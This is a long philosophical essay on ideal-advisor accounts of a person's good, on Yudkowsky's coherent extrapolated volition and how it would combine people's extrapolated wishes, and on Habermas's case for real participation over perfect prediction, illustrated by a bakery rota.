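Sarch (2010) attacks the first premise. He argues that five arguments Rosati gives for tying a person's good to what that person can care about all fail. If something can be good for a woman who is incapable of caring about it, her indifference to the advisor's wishes is no objection to the account. But this defence is awkward for an ideal-advisor theorist, because a main reason to start from a person's desires is the thought that her good must in some way engage her.

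In a friendlier reply, Sobel (2009) argues that people rarely feel alienated from a good just because they did not know they would like it. Parents say "try it, you might like it," and visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good. This reply works well against anyone who ties a person's good to what she already wants. It is weaker against Rosati, because visitors ask people whose tastes they expect to resemble their own, and they may not expect that of the advisor Rosati describes.

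Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, asks what standards A+ should apply when he decides what A ought to want. If A+ wanted leisure for himself and hard labour for A, we would conclude that he perversely wanted A to suffer, not that hard labour was good for A. Railton cannot simply require A+ to be benevolent, because benevolence means aiming at A's good, which is what Railton is trying to define.

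Shemmer instead requires that the advice be reasonable, that the procedure give a determinate answer, and that A+ respect A's autonomy in a minimal sense. A+ may want A to have a desire only if he could justify it to A, or to someone A has good reason to trust. This brings A+ a little closer to a participant in Habermas's discourse, who must offer reasons that others can accept. But A+ need only be *able* to justify the advice, so A may never hear it.

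This narrower version works well in the clearest cases. If A is about to drink petrol because he believes it is gin, A+ can appeal to evidence that anybody could check and to A's wish to stay alive. The version works less well when A+ can appeal only to his own experience. Suppose A has eaten only chocolate ice cream, while A+ has tried vanilla and prefers it. Tasting vanilla caused A+ to like it, but A+'s experience gives A no reason to want vanilla unless vanilla serves an end that A already has or ought to have. By the same reasoning, pineapple would not be good for someone who has never tasted it, even though he would love it.

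Shemmer's harder case is a man who hates homosexuals. His fully informed self spends two weeks on an island with a gay man, loses the hatred and wants to move to San Francisco. Most readers will think the actual man would be happier if he changed in the same way. But nothing his informed self could tell him would give him grounds to believe that. He could more reasonably suppose that the isolation had driven his informed self insane.

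Shemmer says his version avoids the objection that a fully informed advisor is impossible, but he does not present it as a successful defence of Railton. He thinks we must give up either the analysis or some firm intuitions about well-being. The example of the homophobe is some reason to keep the intuitions, because we can think a man's prejudice is bad for him without having an argument that would move him.

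### Are informed desires better or only different?

Loeb opens his article with cases in which information plainly seems to improve a person's desires. He would stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused. He would be less keen to leave philosophy to become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers.

But information can also cause a desire to change without showing that the new desire is better. Suppose a woman wants to fly to her brother's wedding. Every day for a month she vividly and accurately pictures what happens to passengers in a crash, and by the end she no longer wants to go. She knows that crashes are extremely rare, but she can't picture a tiny probability as vividly as a burning cabin. If her good depends on which desires survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts, her wish to go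 has failed the test. Yet the exercise seems to have frightened her without giving her a better reason to stay home.

Railton accepts part of this. He says that when someone learns her better-informed self would not support one of her desires, the adjustment that follows may be "merely psychological" rather than required by logic. He replies that naturalistic theories of value take such psychological facts as basic. That explains why he is willing to start from them, but not how to distinguish the traveller who gives up milk from the woman who gives up the wedding.

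Sobel's defence of idealization offers a way to distinguish them. He argues that a desire based on a false picture of something is not really a desire for that thing as it is. A woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants a marriage she cannot have with him. Information matters because it gives her an accurate sense of what her options would be like. On this view, the frightened traveller has not improved her desires, because she is now averse to a flight far more dangerous than the one she would take. Sobel's standard seems better than counting how often someone has reviewed the facts, but it requires a judgement about which picture is accurate when the facts are all true and only the emphasis is wrong.

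David Enoch's example of the watch, which is worth improving only because it tracks an independent fact, is part of a larger dilemma for theorists who derive a person's good from her desires. They start from desires because they want her good to suit the person she actually is. That is a reason to use her actual desires, but these often give the wrong answers about what is good for her. Her idealized desires give better answers, but the natural explanation is that they track a good that was already there, in which case the desires no longer make anything good. Enoch adds that getting the right answers is not enough, since many quite different theories could be made to yield them.

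Sobel replies that nobody who merely wanted to rig the answers would choose an idealization whose results are so hard to work out. He also notes Enoch's concession that the argument does not count against theorists who openly say the ordinary idea of value is confused and propose an improved one. Sobel lists Brandt and Railton among those who take this approach, so the objection may not apply to two of its most obvious targets.

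Sobel's positive defence of idealizing is that it promises an accurate forecast, and he says that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot deliver one. But his own 1994 article argued that nobody could have such a forecast of all the lives open to a person. He mentions this argument in a footnote, along with similar criticisms by Velleman, Rosati and Loeb, but does not try to answer them there. His reply therefore shows why someone might want a perfect forecast, but not that anyone could have it. Enoch answered him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

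Fumagalli's more modest theory does better here, because ordinary people can forecast a few options reasonably accurately. He argues that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". Sometimes these payoffs are gains or losses by the person's own standards. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a little for each swap until she is back where she started with less money. But if the payoffs include anything beyond what her preferences already favour, Fumagalli needs a measure of welfare that does not come from those preferences, and Enoch can say that the preferences only track welfare. Fumagalli grants that attempts to reconstruct informed preferences usually rest on assumptions about what welfare is.

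Railton can give Enoch a more direct answer, because he thinks there are already facts about a person for A+ to track. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asks which facts these are when something is good in itself. Suppose David is lonely in a foreign city and wants to listen to the radio, unaware that there is a music festival near his flat. Suppose also that music is intrinsically good for him. Zhuang argues that if outside observers cannot tell from the facts that music is good for David, the account relies on what he thinks is good. If they can tell from his present tastes, his good depends on his psychology. If they can tell only from the tastes he would have after idealization, it is unclear why the actual David, who may feel nothing for music now, has any reason to go.

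The objection about present tastes seems weak, because Railton said that a person's good was independent of what anyone *thinks* about it, not of the person's psychology, and he counts Lonnie's tastes among the relevant facts. Zhuang's worry about David's future tastes is harder to dismiss. Railton can point to David's present ability to come to love music, but people can come to love many things, and he still has to explain why developing this taste would be good for David when developing some other taste would not.

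### Using the advisor as evidence

crazy88 and the co-author argue that CEV asks less of an advisor. To work out what humanity would want, an AI might first have to extrapolate the wishes of individuals, and they call this step Personal CEV. Someone who *defines* a person's good needs an account that gives a clear and plausible answer in every case. An AI that is trying to find out what is good for her can use a method that is reasonably accurate and sometimes wrong.

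They illustrate this with a parliamentary model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer simulates many versions of one person, starting from different times in her life and developing in different ways. Some of them then sit in a parliament, where they vote and trade. This offers an answer to what Sobel calls the problem of too many voices. A person's fully informed self at thirty may disagree with her fully informed self at sixty, and letting either decide alone seems arbitrary, but in the parliament both have a vote. No member has to live every life and then recover from amnesia, so Sobel's two objections to that procedure no longer apply.

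No member can compare her own life with all the others either, and some may badly misjudge what they are giving up. That could defeat a definition, but an AI looking for evidence may be able to tolerate it. How serious the mistakes are would depend partly on who is in the parliament. If most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, a random selection would produce what the post calls "a vote by the mad". The programmers might also have obligations to the simulated versions.

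One of Sobel's objections still applies, as crazy88 and the co-author acknowledge. An advisor who has known a vastly better existence may look at the actual person's life as we might look at our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead. The comparison may have biased the advisor against a life that is perfectly good for the person living it. Taking a vote would not help if most of the members shared the bias. The same goes for the trip to the mountains, because if limits help people value things, removing them may distort the evidence in the same direction every time.

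The post deals only with Sobel's objections, but the change from definition to evidence affects the others too. It removes Enoch's objection that idealizing makes sense only when there is something to track. But an AI's designers then have to say what the parliament is supposed to track. People can check a watch against other clocks, but it is much less clear what they could check the parliament's verdict against, apart from the actual person's judgement, which the designers set out to improve.

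Rosati's argument loses some of its force because a person might learn about her good from an advisor quite unlike herself, just as a patient can take her doctor's word about a drug without sharing the doctor's feelings. But if her good has to be something she can care about, a very different advisor may be a poor guide to it. Even excellent evidence about her good does not give anyone the right to act on it against her will.

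The objection that information may change desires without improving them still applies, because evidence is only as reliable as the process that produces it. If a month of vivid crash scenes would frighten every simulated version of the traveller, they would all vote against going to the wedding, but their agreement would not show that she would be better off at home.

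## How would coherent extrapolated volition work out what humanity wants?

While an ideal advisor considers one person's good, Yudkowsky wanted an AI to predict what everybody alive would wish if they were better informed, and to act where those wishes agree. He defines this target in what he calls poetic terms. Four clauses of the definition describe improvements to people: they know more, think faster, are more the people they wished they were, and have grown up farther together. The other clauses allow the AI to act only where its predictions converge and people's wishes support one another, and require it to extrapolate and interpret those wishes as people want it to.

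As a series of steps, the proposal looks roughly like this:

1. Model the mind of each living person.
2. Predict what each of them would want after the four improvements.
3. Measure how unpredictable, self-contradictory and hard to explain each predicted wish is.
4. Look for wishes that many people strongly share and few strongly oppose.
5. Act on those wishes, and keep people's options open elsewhere.

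### Predicting an improved mind

A reader asked Yudkowsky whether the AI would collect people's opinions over history and extend the trends. He replied that he was thinking of a detailed model of each individual mind. The AI would use these models to approximate the result of an imaginary experiment, such as giving a person new knowledge, having them sit and think for a year, or observing what they believe after another fifty years of growing up. What the result would be is a question of fact, which the AI can answer more or less accurately from evidence without anyone running the experiment.

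But the question is that definite only once somebody has described the experiment in detail. The result of a year of thought may depend on which books the person reads first. Railton had the same problem when he hoped to add up the effects of many small changes in belief. Yudkowsky allows that the order may matter, so he wants the AI to work out the range of possible results and be more cautious when the range is wide.

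### The four improvements

The example of Fred and the diamond illustrates "knew more". For "thought faster", Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week's thought, she would see and prefer a much simpler way, using only three ropes and a teddy bear. She still wants the banana, and only her plan has changed. He also includes thinking with more neurons or more computing power under this clause, which could take her far from anything she now understands.

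"Were more the people we wished we were" can change a person's ends. Suppose Fred decides to murder a man called Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. If we could look inside Fred's mind, we would find that he hates Steve and has made up the rest. We would also find that he thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Fred will eventually learn that celestial beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years. With less hatred he would give up the plan and be horrified that he had ever made it. So Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. (He adds that he would not kill Steve in any case. He is asking only whether it would count as helping Fred.)

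Fred's own wish about what kind of person to be counts against the murder, even if he is right about every fact concerning Steve. The clause would help much less with someone proud of his hatred, like the man in Shemmer's example who loses his prejudice only after two weeks on an island. Such a person's present wishes about himself might even strengthen the prejudice, and the AI would have to rely on the other improvements to remove it.

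The last improvement, "had grown up farther together", has the AI model how people influence one another, partly for accuracy and partly because Yudkowsky thinks some of these influences make people nicer. The AI could leave out influences that people would judge not worth extrapolating, such as the most appealing possible trash-talk television show. Habermas also excludes some influences from an ideal discussion, but participants can invoke his rules themselves, whereas in CEV the AI would apply the filter inside its model. This is one reason to doubt that modelled conversation amounts to dialogue.

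A further clause, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", lets people decide which of their desires the AI should consider. The AI first asks whether Fred wants his hatred included, then what Fred wants. This seems circular, because the AI needs some version of Fred to answer the first question. Yudkowsky replies that a definition cannot presuppose itself, but it can improve in rounds. The AI cannot define "wisdom" as what you would mean by it if you were already wise in that sense, but it can ask what you would mean if you knew more and thought faster, then ask that wiser version of you, and so on until the answer stops changing. Each round takes the answer further from the person who exists now, and nothing guarantees that it will settle.

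### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. He calls them ad hoc and expects better theory to replace them.

*Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is. If the AI can predict only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about the banana has spread. The cause may be missing information, a calculation too large to carry out, or real randomness in physics. The third improvement can increase or reduce spread. Someone who has not decided what kind of person to become may be unpredictable in hundreds of other decisions. But someone who cannot choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person.

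*Muddle* is self-contradiction. If you would not want the banana once you had it, but would complain if you didn't get it, your volition is muddled, even though an AI could predict both reactions perfectly. Fred's volition would also be muddled if he refused to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refused to discuss what should happen if he was wrong, and was still indignant when he found box A empty.

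*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now:

- At a short distance, he would readily agree once someone explained it. Fred and the diamond are an example.
- At a medium distance, he would need a long education and much argument, after which the wish would seem obvious. Yudkowsky puts Fred's renunciation of the murder here.
- At a long distance, the present person would find the wish blankly incomprehensible.

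Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, Fred's regret over Steve would seem no stranger to us than his regret over the empty box. So how far a wish is from someone depends partly on what that person is used to.

The woman who pictured plane crashes for a month and lost her wish to fly to her brother's wedding is a harder case. Her fear is predictable, so it has little spread, and it need not be muddled. She can understand it well today, but no argument would make it seem obviously right, so it fits none of the three distances. The AI would probably have to rely on her own wish that such fear not count. If she has no such wish, all three measures might fail to flag the result.

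### Combining the wishes of many people

Extrapolated wishes have *coherence* when many of them strongly agree, with little muddle or spread, and no strong disagreement counters them. Yudkowsky says coherence rises as more people actively agree and falls as more actively disagree, although muddled opposition counts for less. It also rises when people support their wishes with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy.

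So the majority does not necessarily win. In Yudkowsky's example, a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. He does not say what the preferences are about, but suppose 60% would mildly like music in the streets at night, though many of them would complain about the noise once they had it, and 10% would find it unbearable. Under these rules, the 10% might well get their way.

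Yudkowsky also thinks that blocking an action should take less agreement than starting one, because ruling out one narrow set of futures leaves nearly everything else open, whereas steering humanity into one narrow set rules out all the rest. Spread, muddle and distance should therefore weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". For example, if there were an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, he thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

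Extrapolation might increase agreement because some disputes rest on mistakes of fact, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. Yudkowsky also argues that the hatreds of feuding sides tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. He offers no evidence of how much more agreement to expect.

Stuart Armstrong expected the opposite in his 2014 post *CEV*. He argued that people's ideals differ more than their everyday wishes do, so agreement becomes harder to find the more the AI extrapolates. A commenter replied that the AI should construct humanity's coherent volition first and extrapolate it afterwards. Armstrong's worry is reasonable, because Fred's neighbours may not want to become beings of pure energy. But under the commenter's order, the AI could start from an agreement that depends on ignorance. Fred and Ana agreed only while neither knew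 where the diamond was.

Some disagreement may also be harmless. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples. People only need an outcome that satisfies them all, which is sometimes possible without agreement on anything else. How often it is possible depends on what there is to share. It is harder for Fred and Ana, for example, because they have only one diamond.

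### Why Yudkowsky withdrew the rules

Later in the essay, Yudkowsky takes back these rules as fixed parts of the design. He had been treating CEV both as an initial dynamic and as a "Nice Place to Live", his term for a lasting arrangement for human life. In such a place, humanity's extrapolated volition would set background rules of nature, few enough for everyone to learn in a reasonable time, but would not manage the details of anyone's life. It might, for instance, change the rule that people age and slowly lose neurons.

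People who live under such an arrangement may well want it to act slowly, but the same caution is a problem in a starting procedure whose main task is to find a better one. If changing the starting procedure takes near-unanimity, humanity may be stuck with whatever the programmers first wrote. A rule of compromise is especially hard to remove, since people would have to compromise on how to remove it. Yudkowsky concluded that he would want compromise over ordinary rules but not over the rules for making rules, and that a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the initial dynamic completely.

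The rules about coherence and influence therefore became "auxiliary dynamics", optional parts that humanity's volition might choose to add. They could still appear in the initial dynamic if they did not make it too hard to change. Yudkowsky kept the old passage to show that he was still working on the problem. He also kept the exclamation "This essay is already obsolete!" He was complaining that he had mixed up the two purposes, though some readers take the remark for a disavowal of CEV.

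Yudkowsky's reason for the change is good, but the change means that a mistaken majority might face the least resistance when the AI chooses the successor, which is the most consequential thing it would do. The example of 60% and 10% still illustrates how he thought wishes could combine, but it is not CEV's voting rule.

### Choosing a successor, or stopping

Yudkowsky hoped to build an initial dynamic, or starting process, good enough to answer the question "What dynamic for extrapolating a volition would we want?" The answer could replace the programmers' method with a better one, or with something that doesn't extrapolate anyone's wishes. He compares this to building an AI just capable enough to improve its own code. The programmers can revise the starting process for years, and some of their mistakes need not be permanent. They still have to define it precisely, because an AI can't work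 out what humanity wants without some method for doing so.

This is also why he does not begin with an AI that gives each person their own wish. People acting through separate wishes could never jointly change the rules that keep those wishes separate, so any mistake in the rules would be permanent. A shared procedure can still switch to granting individual wishes if people want that, and he expects direct voting to replace it once people are wise enough.

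When there is too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. It should also stop if it cannot predict human moral judgements, or if it predicts that people do not want a machine to predict them. He accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent.

Before the programmers give up, Yudkowsky would let the AI adjust how far it extrapolates and try two different orders of calculation, but nothing more. It should take the first adequate result rather than look for the best one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of his proposal, explains that if programmers tried a dozen definitions, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

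The same danger limits the rule about stopping safely. The AI stops when its own measurements show chaos, so if it is confident in a wrong model of people, it may find little spread and strong agreement and carry on. As a further safeguard, Yudkowsky considers having a Last Judge look at the predicted outcome before anyone sets the AI irrevocably in motion.

### What the 2004 essay leaves open

"This says what I currently want," Yudkowsky writes. "It doesn't say how to do it." The essay contains no algorithm for modelling a mind, no formula for spread, muddle or distance, and no threshold of coherence at which the AI may act.

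Because the essay gives no weights, two teams could follow everything Yudkowsky wrote and build machines that gave opposite answers. Suppose, for illustration, that we multiply the number of people by the strength of their wish. If each of the 60% has a wish of strength 1 and each of the 10% a wish of strength 5, the majority wins by 60 to 50. If we then halve the majority's score because its wish is muddled, the minority wins by 50 to 30. The essay gives no reason to multiply, no size for the discount, and no scale for comparing the strength of different people's wishes. It counts both emotion and settled philosophy as strength, without saying how a furious man compares with a calm one who has thought about the matter for thirty years.

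He says the AI need not predict every person exactly, because some facts about a whole population are easier to predict than facts about one member. For example, it might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposal. That could be enough for CEV to provide what he calls emergency first aid to civilization, which he guesses is all people would want from it. He thinks even rough models of people might correctly predict some of this first aid. But modeling many people improves accuracy only when the errors in the individual models are independent. If every model overstates how much people come to enjoy solitude, combining billions of them will not correct the error.

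The models may also have to be limited in detail, since a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. Yudkowsky therefore considers requiring that the simulations not be sentient. He worries that this could bias the extrapolation, particularly on the question of what makes a simulation sentient, and asks readers to raise the issue again in a year. He also had not solved a problem of circularity. CEV's output depends on what people will value in the future, but that output is also one of the main forces shaping that future, so the calculation could loop forever.

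### Later versions of the idea

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classed the idea as a form of indirect normativity, in which programmers specify a process for finding the values an AI should follow rather than writing down the values themselves. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes CEV as an early version of this approach. The term is useful because it separates the general strategy from the specific clauses of the 2004 proposal. Someone may think that programmers should not choose the values themselves and still reject "grown up farther together" as a way of finding them.

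The restatement on Arbital reduces the improvements to an individual to three: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more knowledge and control of oneself. The third covers most of what the 2004 version handled through Fred's wish to be free of hatred. The new example is a man who believes he wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of his heart. If he saw a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them and change his mind. Arbital concedes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others, and that even a term like "know more" seems value-laden.

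The list of clauses doesn't specify whose wishes to extrapolate. Arbital proposes those of everyone now alive, including young children and people who have never heard of AI. Including other mammals might be a mistake that couldn't be undone, and some of their extrapolated preferences might be very strange. If people would care about animals after reflection, people's extrapolated wishes can protect the animals. The same reasoning applies to including the dead. Arbital presents the living as the obvious group for people to agree on. A commenter on the page replies that this is one choice among many, and that others could argue for counting future generations or weighting people by their present influence. The commenter adds that equal weights take influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, which makes them an odd way to avoid conflict over AI.

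The largest change concerns when to use CEV. In 2004 Yudkowsky discussed it as the task for the first superintelligence. Arbital calls it far too difficult for a first attempt and says that the first AI should probably be a "Task AGI", a general AI that carries out limited jobs. People could still agree in advance to use CEV in a later machine. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron would each object to an AI with the other's figure built in, but they might both accept one that works out the mass from the evidence. People with different moral views could similarly accept CEV before anyone knows what it would produce. The analogy is imperfect because the electron has a mass whatever the physicists think, whereas Arbital admits that two people's extrapolated wishes may differ.

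To combine people's wishes, Arbital uses Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which members use their limited influence on the decisions they care about most. A small group that strongly opposes hurting animals could then get its way, because most people would gain little from hurting them. But members can also use strong wishes as threats. Suppose that if the parliament fails to agree, a lottery makes one member dictator, and that 1% of the members really want everyone else to suffer. If a good future counts as 1, an empty one as 0, and hell as −100, the lottery's expected value to an ordinary member is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, even if every other dictator would provide a good future. She would do better to give the whole future to the 1% in return for a promise not to hurt anyone.

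Thomas Cederborg found this problem, and in a note added in 2023 Yudkowsky agreed that it rules out the lottery as a starting point for negotiation. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV. He also thought that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't try it, even with a long time to deliberate. A different default might avoid Cederborg's problem, but someone still has to choose one, and Yudkowsky did not specify which in the 2004 clauses.

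According to a correction from Yudkowsky in LessWrong's wiki entry on CEV (April 2026 version), "coherent" means that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of what it extrapolates, not that people's wishes will agree. Where a person's volition could settle in several different ways, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not pick one itself.

*Time to think about ASI constitutions*, a forum post from January 2025, objects that CEV makes strong assumptions about convergence. CEV partly answers this objection, because the AI should do little if people agree on little. The post also objects, correctly, that CEV is vague about implementation, and adds that we might find the extrapolated values alien or undesirable. Yudkowsky meant his measure of distance to address that last risk, but after he withdrew the rules, the design did not specify how much a large distance should count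 against a wish.

Recent proposals in AI research tend to be less ambitious than coherent extrapolated volition. *Positive Alignment* aims to help people flourish while many different groups build and use AI for different purposes, and does not assume that flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) would instead train AI to a fixed minimum standard, under which it should be competent and must stay factually accurate, honest and lawful. They argue that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction.

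In 2004, Yudkowsky objected to people writing principles into an AI without asking what happens if the principles are wrong. He said that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three of them wrong. This objection applies less to a short list of minimum standards than to a complete morality, but it still applies. Kazeev and Phan defend their minimum as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. That is a claim about idealized wishes, so they have themselves made a shorter version of the extrapolation that Yudkowsky would leave to an AI.

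Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objects that Yudkowsky did not properly take humanity's consent into account. Liron Shapira, in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?* (2026), holds that consent was already part of CEV. The 2004 design lets humanity refuse. If the extrapolation shows that people would not want the AI to act on it, the AI replaces itself or shuts down. But the AI works out that refusal from its models, without anyone having to ask the people themselves.

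## Must the people affected take part themselves?

A bakery with forty employees needs a rule about who works nights. The newest staff work them now, and some have complained. The owner could call a meeting. But suppose she has a machine that predicts, without error, everything her staff would say at the meeting and how it would end. It predicts that they would all agree to take turns, so she pins up a new rota without asking anyone.

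The imaginary machine helps sort Habermas's reasons for requiring a real discussion. Some concern knowledge, and good enough predictions would weaken them. Others concern who has the authority to settle the matter, and these would count against the owner, and against CEV, even if the predictions were perfect.

### Four reasons for holding the meeting

People tend to distort interests that they only imagine. Habermas complains that Kant expected each of us to enter everybody else's situation through imagination alone. That may work among people who live similarly, but it is unreliable among people with different traditions and different ideas of who they are. A bakery owner, for example, imagines that anyone who works nights would like more money. Irena, who works nights there, would rather have the same nights every week, because she has to find someone to sit with her father. The owner has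 never had to arrange this and doesn't think of it.

A perfect forecast would take account of Irena's father, so this reason depends on the limits of what the forecaster knows. It is still a good reason for anyone with an ordinary imagination, especially an employer who is likely to make mistakes that save her money.

Habermas also treats each person as the final judge of his or her own interests, even though people can be wrong about them. Railton's Lonnie was wrong about the milk, and Irena may be wrong about what night work is doing to her health. Habermas may mean partly that Irena usually knows more about her own life than her colleagues do. The machine would do better than Irena in this respect, since it could foresee regrets that she cannot.

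But being the final judge can also mean that others may correct Irena, though they may not answer for her. In his introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action*, McCarthy connects equal respect with each participant's right to answer "yes" or "no" to the reasons that others offer. Habermas calls these answers "nonsubstitutable", so the machine may not answer yes for Irena even though it can predict that she would.

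Another reason for people to take part themselves is that they must be able to criticize how others describe their own needs. One of the bakers, Tomas, says he needs flexibility. Irena points out that his flexibility means everyone else learns their shifts the day before. After some argument, he decides that what he really wants is to be able to swap a shift when his daughter is ill, which is much easier to arrange. Habermas expects participants to challenge one another's self-descriptions like this, and to be willing to revise their own.

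The machine could predict this exchange, but Tomas has not actually had it and still thinks he needs flexibility. The new rota suits what he would have wanted after the meeting, so he may resent it even though the forecast was right. The owner could give him a transcript of the imaginary meeting. If he read it and changed his mind, he would have had some of the discussion, but without the chance to reply.

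Finally, taking part forms a common will. Habermas writes that agreement on a norm expresses both the fallible reason of people who convince one another and the freedom of people who regard themselves as authors of the norms they live under. The machine might reproduce all the reasoning, but its forecast would not make the bakers authors of the rota. Similarly, a bank may know for certain that Irena would sign a loan agreement if it sent her one, but she owes the bank nothing under that agreement until she signs.

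### How far does the argument from authority go?

The loan is an easy case because it does not exist until somebody agrees to it. Moral norms may be different. Many people think torture would be wrong even if nobody had ever agreed that it was. In their view, a discussion can only help people find out what is wrong, and a perfect prediction of the discussion would help just as much.

Habermas would reply that people partly construct moral norms, and that only participants have access to the social world in which norms hold. If he is right, the owner can describe very well how her staff would come to recognize a rule, but they have not actually recognized it. Without the claim that people partly construct norms, Habermas's case for real discussion rests mostly on people's ignorance of one another.

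Even then, it seems wrong to impose a rota on forty adults who could easily have discussed it, but discourse ethics may not be able to explain why. For Habermas, the rules of argument bind people only while they argue, and the owner never entered into argument with her staff. To say that she has wronged them, he needs a moral norm that requires employers to consult their staff.

This norm would also have to pass (U), and the owner could use her machine to predict whether it would. Perhaps the machine would predict that her staff, who are tired of meetings, would let it replace the meetings. But their permission would itself be only a prediction, so anyone who doubts that a forecast can stand in for consent has the same reason to doubt this permission. CEV has the same problem when the AI predicts whether people would want a machine to predict them.

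Apel raises a different difficulty in the essay that Benhabib and Dallmayr reprint. He argues that planners who rely on predictions want people to be both autonomous subjects and objects that planners can regulate. But people who learn of a prediction may react to it and make it false. Marx predicted that workers would become steadily poorer. Apel thinks this largely failed to happen because workers responded to the prediction by forming trade unions and governments responded with social reforms.

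The bakers might similarly reject the rota because the owner predicted they would accept it. A better machine could allow for this reaction and search for a forecast that would stay true after they heard it, but there may not be one. If the owner kept the forecast secret, the staff could not undermine her prediction about the imaginary meeting by reacting to it, but they would also have no chance to dispute the reasons for the rule.

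Apel's alternative is long-term planning through "constantly renewed consultation and agreement" among all mature people. He admits that this looks utopian compared with how modern societies are run. But it lets people respond to a plan by changing it, whereas a planner who relies on a forecast has reason to hope they won't respond at all.

### The word "could"

Habermas's own principle (D) makes the contrast between discourse ethics and prediction less sharp than it has appeared so far. The 1983 wording mentioned both actual and possible approval, but in the versions from the 1990s only "could" remains.

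He has good reason to include "could". If only actual approval counted, a rule against beating apprentices would have been invalid in every workshop where nobody had discussed it. And if a master forbade his apprentices to discuss anything, they could never have a valid complaint against him. Because (D) refers to what people *could* accept, critics can condemn a practice even where those who benefit from it have prevented any discussion.

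But if a norm is valid because people could agree to it, it is already valid before they meet. They learn from the discussion which norms are valid, and they could learn the same from a good enough prediction. Habermas can still say that for real people, with no perfect machine, discussion is much the best way to find out, but he would then be relying on one of the reasons about knowledge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a way to keep some of the reasons about authority. In its account of (U), participants "ascertain the validity of moral norms, or institute them." Someone might be able to ascertain by prediction that a norm could win everyone's agreement, but the participants have to institute it themselves. On this reading, the bakery owner may have found a valid rule for night work, but her staff have not yet made it their rule. The distinction is fairly clear in a workplace,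 where people often make rules, and less clear for a norm such as the one against torture, which did not begin with a group deciding to adopt it.

### Can a judgement belong to a group?

In *Discourse and morality*, McMahon (2000; summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) argues that (U) can be read in two very different ways. On a *weak* reading, each baker decides independently whether taking turns would serve everyone's interests, and the norm passes if their judgements agree. They could write their answers on slips of paper and never speak. On a *strong* reading, they can only make this judgement together.

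McMahon thinks Habermas and his follower William Rehg hold the strong view, and that it is incoherent. The view requires everyone to suspend judgement until all the others have voted, which leaves nobody with a reason to judge the norm from her own perspective. It also makes a valid norm impossible to break. If the norm's validity depends on everyone's joint support, a baker who skips his night shift withdraws his, so the norm ceases to be valid and his colleagues can no longer say he did anything wrong.

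Habermas has a fairly good answer to the second point. He expects that people will sometimes break norms they accept, so a baker who stays in bed and misses a shift may still fully agree with the rota.

The point about suspending judgement is harder to answer, but people can judge as a group without each holding back an opinion until the others have given theirs. Irena might arrive convinced that everyone should take turns, hear from an older colleague that changing shifts ruins his sleep for weeks, and change her mind. She had reasons for her opinion both before and after he spoke, but at first she lacked good reason to claim that everyone could accept her proposal. The weak reading doesn't require this discussion, since it would allow opinions to be collected on slips of paper, and Irena's slip would have recorded her original opinion.

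This answer creates a problem, though, because if the older man's reasons are what changed Irena's mind, a machine that knew about his sleep could predict the change. Habermas can avoid the incoherence by letting people judge individually and test their judgements together, but a prediction can then reproduce more of what they do.

### Speaking for people who are absent

Habermas has several replies to critics who think a few advocates for absent people are hardly better than one person imagining the discussion alone.

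One reply is that even a solitary judge has to do more than Kant asked. She has to ask whether each of the others could will a rule for everybody, given how they understand themselves and the world, and not just whether she could. Habermas says this places a greater burden of justification on her. The reply shows that his test differs from Kant's, but not that it takes more than one person to carry it out.

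A better reply is that another person can say something unexpected. When Irena argues both sides in her head, she also decides when the other side has run out of objections, but she cannot decide this for Tomas. Two advocates with the same background may overlook the same things, so the advantage is small for them and grows as the group becomes more varied.

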